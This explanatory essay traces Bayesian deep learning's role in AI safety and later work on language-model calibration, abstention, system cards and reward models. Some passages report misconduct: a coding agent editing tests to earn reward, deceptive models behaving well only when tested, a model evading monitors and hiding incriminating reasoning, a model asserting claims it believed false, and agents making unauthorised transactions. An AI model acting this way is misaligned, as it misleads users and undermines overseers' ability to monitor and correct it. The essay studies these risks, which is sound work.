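Marius Hobbhahn started a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning in Tübingen in 2020 because he thought it was relevant to AI safety. He hoped that a framework as general as Bayes' rule might scale to very capable AI, and he expected uncertainty estimates to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On 11 January 2022 he wrote in a forum post, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, that he now thought this unlikely.

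The most capable AI seemed likely to come from very large networks, and making those Bayesian would take a lot of computation. After about a year of work on such methods, he found their uncertainty estimates mediocre. Bayesian versions of new models also tended to arrive years late, which he considered far too slow for safety-critical uses. Finally, he argued that quantifying a very capable system's misalignment would not correct it. Better algorithms could in principle reduce the computation and delay, but they would not solve this last problem.

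Farquhar replied the same day. He had begun his own doctorate for the same reason and shared the doubts about long-term safety. But he still thought that probability theory describes the correct way to learn from evidence, and that many potential failures of advanced AI involve "dangerous mistaken generalization". He warned against overfitting to recent trends, since deep reinforcement learning had looked just as remarkable before language models did. His own plans, which had little to do with weight posteriors, were to use the successes and failures of approximate inference as a guide to what approximate alignment might mean, and to search for dangerous failures among too many possible inputs to score one by one.

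Mark van der Wilk, who works on Bayesian machine learning, agreed that it had little to offer deep learning at the time. He partly blamed the choice of problems. Researchers kept applying it to prediction tasks with large, fixed datasets, where ordinary deep learning works well and uncertainty hardly matters. Uncertainty matters more when data are scarce, when beliefs need updating, or when a system has to decide how to act. He also thought that much recent progress came from setting up problems in new ways, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. In his view, people who have just posed a new problem use the easiest tool. He stayed in the field because he expected Bayesian inference to eventually give deep learning new abilities.

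The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, who replied on 17 January, was more positive. She noted that some proposed safety methods use confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors, so they need a measure of uncertainty. She also thought it might be important to control the prior explicitly, to build in the assumptions a system needs to learn what people value, though other methods might do this too. Both points are reasons to want trustworthy uncertainty, but neither requires it to come from a distribution over a neural network's weights.

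Hobbhahn later collected the answers in an overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, and added another objection. He expected very capable AI to be a messy patchwork of modules, which might not be Bayesian as a whole even if each module were Bayesian about its own task. McAllister and colleagues had faced a similar problem with cars, because nobody knew how the errors of several approximate components would add up. Hobbhahn also expected the biggest long-run risks to come from deception and from inner alignment, which concerns whether the goals a network acquires match the ones its developers trained it on. He thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, was better suited to these risks. In his view, probably fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on Bayesian methods, as a hedge in case deep learning stopped improving.

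### Mistakes and wrong goals

Taken literally, Hobbhahn's argument about misalignment would count against every kind of test. Apollo Research, which he later co-founded, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Finding that a model schemes does not make it honest, but the developer can then delay its release or retrain it. The argument is stronger if the claim is that epistemic uncertainty measures the wrong thing, and whether that is true depends on the type of failure.

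A program that misreads an unfamiliar scan fails because it lacks relevant training data. Gal used "AI safety" in his thesis to refer to this type of failure, and Hobbhahn's argument does not address it.

Suppose a delivery robot trained only in buildings where the post room had a red door. Going to the post room and going to the red door always earned the same reward, so the data cannot distinguish the two goals. In a new building, the red door leads to the boiler room. A robot that learned to look for red doors will travel there efficiently and safely, but it will deliver the post to the wrong room. Hobbhahn's overview describes this combination, in which capabilities generalise to a new setting but goals do not, as a recipe for failure. It adds that most academic work on robustness is about capabilities.

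A posterior could help the robot, because both goals fit the data. If half the sampled networks head for the post room and half for the red door, their disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and the robot can stop and ask. But colour may be easier to learn than the purpose of a room. If 95% of the networks follow the colour, the disagreement is only 0.29 bits, and if they all do, it is zero. Whether this warning is reliable therefore depends on the prior and the approximation, as it did for unfamiliar images. Farquhar's remark about mistaken generalisation applies to cases like this one, and here Hobbhahn's argument is too strong.

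The argument is much stronger when the reward itself is wrong. A coding agent that has often earned its reward by editing the tests it must pass has no reason to be uncertain that this works. The developer needs it to be uncertain whether the reward reflects what people want, but records of rewards contain no evidence about that. The developer has to build this uncertainty into the model from the start, for example by having it treat the reward as imperfect evidence of the real goal. That means choosing what the model should be uncertain about, which is close to Kosoy's point about controlling the prior. A more accurate posterior over the weights of a reward predictor would not supply this uncertainty.

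A deceptive model would be even harder to catch because it would know what its developers want and behave well whenever it expected a test. Networks sampled from nearby weights would probably behave well too, leaving no disagreement to measure. Separately trained networks might have different hidden aims, but comparing them would reveal this only on inputs where at least one network acted on its aim. This is speculation that none of the experiments described so far tested.

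Safety researchers came to make a similar distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats mistakes as a category of risk separate from misalignment. A researcher who worries mostly about misalignment has good reason to work on something other than weight uncertainty. This doesn't explain why makers of cars and medical devices did without Bayesian neural networks, since the failures they worry about are largely mistakes.

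### Where the researchers went

Hobbhahn's CV lists a grant to explore the role of Bayesian methods in AI safety, followed by research on deceptive alignment. He co-founded Apollo Research in May 2023 and became its chief executive. In Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he says the company focuses on the risks of scheming. According to his Foresight Institute profile, *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's evaluations appear in the system cards (developers' published reports on the testing of new models) for OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

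Two leading developers were including tests for scheming in their reports on their models within about three years of the company's founding. Adopting these tests was probably easier than adopting Bayesian networks would have been, because an outside evaluator can test a finished model, while a distribution over weights makes extra work for the developer. The tests also address the kind of failure that Hobbhahn thought uncertainty estimates would miss.

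Farquhar joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022, according to his page, *Sebastian Farquhar*, on the website of OATML, Gal's Oxford research group. In his MATS profile, *Sebastian Farquhar*, he gives his main professional goal as reducing the expected harm from catastrophically bad outcomes of very capable AI. He continued to work on uncertainty, and with Gal and others he developed a way to estimate it for a language model's answers using a single, unmodified model. His other work moved further from Bayesian neural networks. The bibliography ML Anthology, under *Farquhar, Sebastian*, lists a 2025 paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking.

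Gal became the first research director of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* quotes the taskforce's concerns, which included AI that writes software well enough to increase cyber threats and AI that models biology well enough to increase biological ones. A model that helps an attacker may be correct and justifiably confident, so an alarm for uncertain answers would miss it. Gal later became a research director at the taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, which lists him on its staff page, *Yarin Gal*. His 2026 papers, listed by ML Anthology under *Gal, Yarin*, include one on filtering training data to make the safeguards of openly released models harder to remove.

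Mrinank Sharma made a similar move. In 2023 he and Farquhar published a paper on whether Bayesian neural networks need a distribution over all their weights. He went on to lead safeguards research at Anthropic, according to a University of Oxford list of former students.

These careers fit the view that safety researchers had come to see the problem differently, but people also change jobs for pay, computing power or colleagues. A handful of cases also doesn't show how many others left Bayesian research or why. Wilson and van der Wilk stayed in the field. Gal and van der Wilk joined SOFAIR, a new British laboratory. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* lists uncertainty awareness among the weaknesses of modern AI that the laboratory wants to address.

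### A defence by 25 researchers

In July 2024, 25 researchers, including Wilson, Aitchison and Philipp Hennig, Hobbhahn's doctoral supervisor, published a defence of the field. *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou et al., 2024) acknowledged that adoption had been "sluggish" in both research and applications. It denied that deep learning had made uncertainty obsolete and attributed the slow adoption mainly to the difficulty of scaling Bayesian methods to large networks.

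Papamarkou and colleagues opened with an example from January 2024. Two chat assistants, one using GPT-4 and the other Llama 2, gave confident wrong answers about OS(=O)(=O)O, a text notation for sulphuric acid that can be looked up on Wikipedia. The example shows that language models of the time could be overconfident, but the researchers did not test whether averaging over a posterior would have fixed the problem.

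They also wrote that estimating uncertainty should take no more computation than training an ordinary network, because otherwise it might be wiser to spend the computation on better predictions. This condition helps explain what developers did. They added that even industry leaders were short of processors for training a single large model, so being able to train the members of an ensemble in parallel was little help.

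Computation is a weaker explanation for smaller networks. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that a Laplace approximation adds no computation to training and afterwards needs only about as much as a few more passes through the data. They also cite a Bayesian network that needs as few as a quarter of the parameters of its ordinary counterpart. But the Laplace approximation has a defect that more computation does not remove. One can describe the same network with different sets of parameters, much as one can describe a square by its side or its area. The approximation can give different uncertainties for each description, although the choice of description should not affect them.

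The Bayesian techniques that Papamarkou and colleagues list as developed for large language models all date from 2024, four years after GPT-3, which gives some support to Hobbhahn's complaint about delay. The long delay came with models so large that most existing approximations were impractical, and was not general to the field. Researchers had applied MC dropout to the image networks of the time in 2015, and an ensemble needs no new method.

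Two other details suggest that a lack of interest in uncertainty was not the main obstacle. Papamarkou and colleagues report that scientists who want a Bayesian method for computationally demanding work, such as the search for new materials, still tend to prefer Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution directly over functions, without a neural network's weights. Their paper also lists areas in which Bayesian deep learning has shown "substantial potential". Its reference for autonomous driving is the 2017 proposal by McAllister and colleagues, and one of its references for healthcare is the benchmark by Band and colleagues. The paper was written to promote the field, so it would have been a natural place to mention any such system that a manufacturer had put into service by 2024.

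### Three motions at Dagstuhl

That November, 38 researchers met for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. One of the organisers was Zoubin Ghahramani, who had derived MC dropout with Gal. In *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues report that Bayesian deep learning often had less practical effect than expected. They attribute this partly to researchers hoping for more than Bayesian methods could deliver and overlooking simpler alternatives, such as conformal prediction or rescaling a network's confidence after training. Some researchers lost faith in Bayesian methods after the disappointing results.

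The participants debated three motions.

| Motion | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| "Bayes' theorem is broken for making predictions with large models" | Beliefs should be about things in the world, and weights are abstract. Priors are often wrong, exact inference is often infeasible, and simpler methods need less computation. | The theorem applies to a model of any size, and the faults lie in how people implement it. Approximations can work well, especially when updating a trained model on a small dataset. |
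| "We can build subjective Bayesian priors for NNs that we actually believe in" | Experts can contribute what they know, and a prior over functions may be easier to specify than one over weights. | Individual weights have no clear meaning, and no general theory explains why Bayesian methods would work in every case. |
| "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" | Language models dominate the field, so a method that cannot handle them will lose its relevance. | Small datasets, scientific experiments and clinical trials still need Bayesian methods, and a language model could itself serve as a prior. |

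The debate on the first motion ended without a clear consensus. Its opponents are right that a bad approximation does not refute the theorem, and the most careful sampling of an image classifier had produced good predictions on familiar images. But a manufacturer has to use an implementation, so the distinction between the theorem and its approximations matters more to theorists than to engineers.

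For a problem like the one in the dead-pixel experiments, a designer could use a prior over functions to specify directly that specks in the corner of an image should not affect the answer. This is easier than working out which weights to restrict, but the designer still has to anticipate the specks.

On the third motion, the opponents give sound examples but concede a good deal in doing so. If Bayesian methods are mainly for small datasets and experiments, they could be useful to a hospital without becoming standard for frontier models.

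Participants in the seminar also called measuring uncertainty a key benefit of Bayesian methods, but admitted that other methods can sometimes do it. They considered one benefit unique to Bayesian methods, which was updating a model with new data without retraining it from scratch. They picked learning from a continuing stream of data as the most promising application. This is useful, but it serves a different purpose from the warning system that Gal and Kendall had proposed for cars. None of the 16 talk abstracts mentions a safety standard or a regulator.

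Some speakers questioned the field's basic assumptions. Eric Nalisnick had found that treating only part of a network as uncertain gave competitive uncertainty estimates. In his experiments, a distribution over all the weights brought no measurable benefit, and he doubted it ever could. Yingzhen Li was more optimistic and predicted that Bayesian networks would soon need no more computing resources than ordinary ones. She thought the field had largely ignored designing algorithms and hardware together.

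Few of the people who would have had to adopt the methods attended. The list of participants includes two researchers from Google DeepMind and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is weak evidence about the companies' interests, but it suggests that the discussion was mostly among academics.

### What researchers and companies gain

Of the many explanations for weak adoption that appeal to incentives, the best supported is that researchers compete on accuracy. Papamarkou and colleagues write that standard image benchmarks reward only predictive performance, where non-Bayesian methods usually have the advantage. They were defending their own field, but the accuracy results on road scenes and CIFAR-10 support their claim. A researcher who wanted to top an accuracy table had little reason to use a Bayesian network. Nobody in these discussions measured how many projects this discouraged.

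Tests that ignored uncertainty are only part of the explanation, because better tests existed. According to OATML's summary, Filos and colleagues built their eye-scan benchmark because methods that excelled on the usual small regression datasets often failed in medical or automotive use. By 2021 the Uncertainty Baselines collection offered 19 methods on 9 tasks, each with at least five measures of performance. The same year, a competition scored approximations by how closely they matched the posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Many such comparisons favoured ensembles, though, so a better benchmark could also give researchers a reason to leave Bayesian methods. In 2024 the Dagstuhl participants still complained that the field relied too heavily on vision benchmarks, and they proposed judging methods by the value of the decisions they lead to.

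Papamarkou and colleagues also say directly that applying Bayesian methods to a real problem is more complex than using an off-the-shelf network, and that this limits adoption. Uncertainty Baselines lists the computing power needed for extensive tuning among the reasons why fair comparisons were rare. Blundell and colleagues had needed to search for a good prior, even though Bayesian methods are supposed to reduce tuning by letting one put a prior on a setting instead of searching for its best value. Software had become less of an obstacle by 2024, when there were several free libraries, including one that adds a Laplace approximation to a trained network. If inconvenience had been the main problem, these libraries should have led to much wider use, but the 2024 complaints suggest that they had not.

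The social explanations are mostly conjecture. Farquhar thought that people crowd into whatever is fashionable, which at the time meant language models. The Dagstuhl report urges reviewers to focus more on what Bayesian papers might contribute and less on their flaws, which suggests that participants thought reviews had been too harsh, but it gives no rejection rates. Some funding was available. Hobbhahn received a grant to look for uses of Bayesian methods in safety and came back sceptical. Van der Wilk mentioned a more practical barrier, that few organisations can do research on very large models. A university group could show that its method worked on a small network but be unable to test whether it worked on models as large as a frontier developer's.

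Companies may also lose customers if their products often decline to answer. Suppose one assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Another declines the 20 it has the lowest confidence on, 12 of which it would have got wrong, so it gives 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The second makes less than half as many errors, but a customer who counts only useful answers will prefer the first. The second is better if a wrong answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, which is certainly true for a drug dose but may not be for a restaurant recommendation.

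This explanation is plausible, and some tests of language models create the same incentive by giving no credit for "I don't know", but it is a conjecture without evidence from companies' internal decisions. It also applies to every method that makes a system decline uncertain cases, including a simple confidence threshold on one network, so it cannot explain why companies would avoid Bayesian networks in particular. A product that declines some cases can still be sold. The US regulator authorised IDx-DR even though it gives no result when the quality of the photographs is too low.

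## 2022 to 2026: how the confidence of language models is measured

To decline the right questions, a system must estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Starting in 2022, researchers found several ways to get this estimate from a single language model, by asking it to judge its own answers or by sampling several answers and comparing them. These methods don't require a distribution over the weights, and a developer can apply most of them to a model that has already been trained.

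### Asking the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D serve as its confidence in each option. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite with image classifiers, where the larger, modern network was overconfident. Aitchison's argument about single-pass training may explain the difference, since language models train on most of their text only once, while image classifiers train on the same pictures many times.

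An open question has no list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). The estimate improved when they first showed the model several of its own sampled answers and then had it judge one of them. If a model proposes 1912 as the date of an event, and its other attempts are 1915, 1921 and 1908, the variety is a reason to doubt the first answer.

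"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) describes training models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. This worked well on the kinds of task used in training and partly generalized to others, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new tasks. A developer who had set a confidence threshold using trivia questions could not assume that it would suit questions about code. Distribution shift had caused the same problem for image classifiers.

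A model can also misreport whether it can answer a question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know when asked whether it knew the answer. On another question, the same model replied that it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its replies consistent in both cases. These are selected examples, but they suggest that accurately reporting what it knows is a separate skill that developers have to train into a model.

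### What preference training does to calibration

Before a language model becomes a chat assistant, developers usually train it further to produce answers that people prefer. They often use a reward model, a separate network that learns from human judgements how to score answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after this training on part of a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The expected calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074.

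The two stages reward different things. Suppose the training data support answer A with a probability of 70% and answer B with 30%. Pre-training uses the log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the next stage pays one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns an average of

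0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points

A model that always answers A earns 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the evidence for A is no stronger than before. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the pre-trained model.

Human raters' preferences may make this worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists preference training among the causes of overconfidence because it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The arithmetic above shows that calibration can suffer even if a confident tone never fools the raters.

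Kadavath and colleagues also found poor calibration after preference training, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it. Guo and colleagues had applied the same correction to image classifiers. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and someone using a chat assistant sees only the text, which may include the word "certainly" whether or not the correction has been applied.

### Ten answers and three meanings

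The probabilities a language model assigns to free text combine uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about words and grammar. If a model splits its probability equally between "She was born in Leeds" and "Her birthplace was Leeds", it has one bit of uncertainty about the wording and none about the city. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) separates the two kinds of uncertainty and warns that token probabilities can mislead for this reason.

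Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a remedy called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2024. It needs one unmodified model and works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness that its answers can vary.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. A second language model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a group only if each implies the other. "Born in Leeds" implies "born in England", but the reverse is false, so these would go into separate groups.
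3. Calculate the entropy over the groups instead of over the sentences.

The simplest version estimates the probability of each group from its share of the answers, with the formula that *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting and reducing false statements by language models, gives as

p_k = (answers in group k) / (all answers)

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose the question is where a certain engineer was born. Six answers mean Leeds, three mean York and one means Hull. With base-2 logarithms, the semantic entropy is

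H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits

after rounding. *HalluScan* divides the result by its largest possible value, here log₂ 10 = 3.32, which gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it, if that is available.

The table compares this with ordinary entropy when all ten answers have different wording.

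| Meaning of the ten answers | Entropy over wordings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All Leeds | 3.32 | 0.00 |
| Six Leeds, three York, one Hull | 3.32 | 1.30 |
| Ten different cities | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, that chance was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy. Semantic entropy was clearly better than the other two, but it still put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

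A doctor or lawyer could use such a score to decide which answers to check first, but it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A model asked several times to name a city in Yorkshire might answer Leeds, York, Hull and Sheffield, all correct. The semantic entropy would be high even though the model knew the answer. The score measures the spread of one network's answers, whereas the epistemic part of Depeweg and colleagues' formula requires several networks whose predictions can differ.

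### Making it cheaper

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a second model must then compare them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls semantic entropy a state-of-the-art method that requires a lot of computation, and offers a Bayesian way to estimate the entropy from fewer samples.

Estimating probabilities by counting answers works badly with few samples. If a model gives the same answer twice, the estimated probability of that answer is 1 and the estimated entropy is zero, although two samples are little evidence. Suppose there are two possible meanings and every probability for the first is equally plausible beforehand. After two answers with the first meaning, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 3/4, so some uncertainty remains. This calculation infers only how often the model gives each answer. The model's weights stay fixed,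 so the calculation needs far less computation than a posterior over billions of weights.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* uses small classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from a network's internal signals. The researchers calculated semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, then trained the probes to predict those scores. A developer can then estimate the score for a new question without sampling ten answers, which is practical for a busy service. However, the probe is another trained model, and it may fail on questions unlike those in its training set.

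### When all ten answers are wrong

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Semantic entropy detects hallucinations that change from one attempt to the next, as when a model makes up a birthplace. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes these confabulations as an important subset of hallucinations. If a model has learned a popular myth, it may repeat the myth in every answer, which gives an entropy of zero. A program that referred only high-entropy answers to a person would miss this error.

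A posterior over the weights would probably not solve this problem, because networks that fit the same text would all produce the myth. It could help more when one network gives the same wrong answer every time to a question that its training data don't settle. This benefit is plausible because sampling part of Llama 3's weights improved its detection of unfamiliar text, but that result doesn't show that sampling weights would detect wrong answers better than semantic entropy does.

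Confidence measures also miss statements that a model's own information contradicts, because ten samples under the same instructions could easily agree. Anthropic tests for such statements with MASK, which first establishes what a model states as its belief and then presses it to say otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model contradicted its stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models across 904 prompts. When the system prompt asked it to, the model would write that the moon landing was fake. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but judged the request to be low in harm.

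### Why guessing pays

An uncertainty score is of limited use if training teaches a model to answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests encourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

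They proved this for a more general case, in which the model's uncertainty also covers which answers a grader will accept. Every possible grader gives abstentions 0 and accepts at least one real answer, so the chances of acceptance, added up over all the real answers, come to at least 1. Since there are finitely many answers, at least one has a chance above zero, and that answer has a better expected score than abstaining.

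Their proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Imagine two models that both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others.

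| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The usual score ranks the first model higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers to gain four right ones.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed influential tests and found that this kind of grading was common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Many tests also use a language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues point out that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

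The arithmetic is sound, but it describes what a test rewards, and companies don't have to train their models to score well on public tests. How much the tests shape that training is harder to establish. Wrong answers also have an earlier cause. Kalai and colleagues explain that a model cannot reliably learn arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from a single mention. With better scoring, a model could learn to decline such questions, but it would still lack the facts.

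### Paying for "I don't know"

Two later experiments changed the reward, and the results of both fit a simple rule. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above r. The usual tests set r to 0.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, giving it a full point for either a correct answer or a clear statement of uncertainty. The original model rarely abstained. The table shows its results on GPQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, many of them obscure.

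| Test | Right among answered, before | Abstained, after | Right among answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 22.3% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | 49.4% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

Out of 100 PopQA questions, the retrained model answered about 18 correctly and 27 wrongly. If the original model had answered all of them, it would have got about 22 right and 78 wrong. The retrained model's abstentions therefore removed most of the errors but few of the correct answers. It was still wrong on 60% of the questions it answered, so an answer could not be trusted just because the model had not abstained.

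This scheme sets r to 1, so a model could earn the full reward by never answering anything. Qwen3-8B did not do this, but a developer who trained with this reward alone for longer would have to watch for it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. Raising it reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so the researchers could choose the balance between the two. Moderate rewards worked best, particularly for larger models.

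Both experiments support the view that models guess partly because training rewards guessing. They also suggest that a single network contains enough information about its own reliability for useful abstention. A developer who can get useful abstentions by changing a reward has less reason to build a posterior over the weights.

### Confidence in the system cards

By autumn 2026 at least one leading developer was reporting results from the kind of test that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without web access on AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. The net score is the share of correct responses minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5 with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which was slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, and above all other Claude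 models. It abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

A net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, can hide large differences in how often a model misleads people with wrong answers. A model with 70 right answers, 13 wrong answers and 17 abstentions scores 0.57, the same as a model with 60 right answers, 3 wrong answers and 37 abstentions.

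Abstention is also a narrower test than calibration. It shows how a model behaves around one threshold, but a hospital that wanted to refer every answer below 95% confidence would need to know whether answers given with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time. Anthropic's results on factual questions include the three counts but no calibration error. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where the new model was described as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The phrase came from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research scenarios, and it meant that the model overrated small variations on existing work. This is a useful warning, but it is a judgement about the quality of the model's ideas, and no one had expressed that judgement in probabilities.

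For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors, then counted how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Hard cases from real use are a good basis for comparing two models, but neither count measures whether Astra expressed less confidence when it was wrong. OpenAI also gave models tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. This test measures whether a model reports a limitation it can observe directly, which is easier than estimating whether a remembered fact is right.

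OpenAI's blog post for the launch gave each model's best score across effort levels. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said in Fortune (2026) that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Google puts more weight on accuracy in its published figures. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This figure does not show how many of the other 27.9% the model declined to answer and how many it got wrong. The model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash lists hallucinations as a general limitation of such models.

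These measurements use a single set of weights. Anthropic ran all its honesty tests on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. The table of contents in that model's card has no heading that refers to an ensemble or a posterior over weights, and OpenAI's opening list of the seven most important points about Astra's safety doesn't include the model's uncertainty about its answers. Either company could still use an ensemble internally, but neither presents one as a main safeguard.

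### Thresholds for capability instead of confidence

The developers' safety frameworks instead assess how much harm a model could do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, testing whether a model has reached them, and preparing measures to reduce the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tie safeguards to thresholds. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, so even internal use required safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

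Better calibration would not reduce these risks. The decisions still depend on uncertainty, but on the company's uncertainty about the model. Anthropic, for example, raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Developers use several layers of safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, measures to control the AI, and restricted access for trusted users as mitigations. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content and can block an answer or pass the conversation to a less capable model. OpenAI describes alignment training as its main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional one. A monitor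 checks what a model writes and does for signs of harmful behaviour, so it can catch a confident model that is wrong or deceptive if the signs are visible. Both companies warn that monitoring may become harder. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI has also kept something close to Gal's idea of handing decisions to a person, but with a different trigger. Under its confirmation policy, an agent must get the user's approval before certain consequential actions, such as purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous tasks.

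| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made the most difference for the older model, whose rate of unauthorised transactions fell by about four fifths. The policy applies however confident the agent is, so it doesn't depend on calibration. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions need approval, and an agent that misreads a situation may fail to classify its next action as one of them.

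## 2022 to 2026: ensembles and uncertainty in learning from human preferences

Monitors and confirmation rules act on a model already in use, but developers can also use uncertainty earlier, when they train the model on human preferences. The reward model that scores its answers is itself a network trained on limited data, so its scores can be uncertain. From 2022, several groups applied ensembles and other uncertainty estimates to reward models, and one published training recipe included a method related to deep ensembles.

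### From comparisons to a score

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a mark. A developer therefore collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model r, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next token. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B for a prompt x:

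p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average log-probability of the choices people made. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this is a problem for ensembles, because the lowest of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different zero point. They add a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison adding up to about zero.

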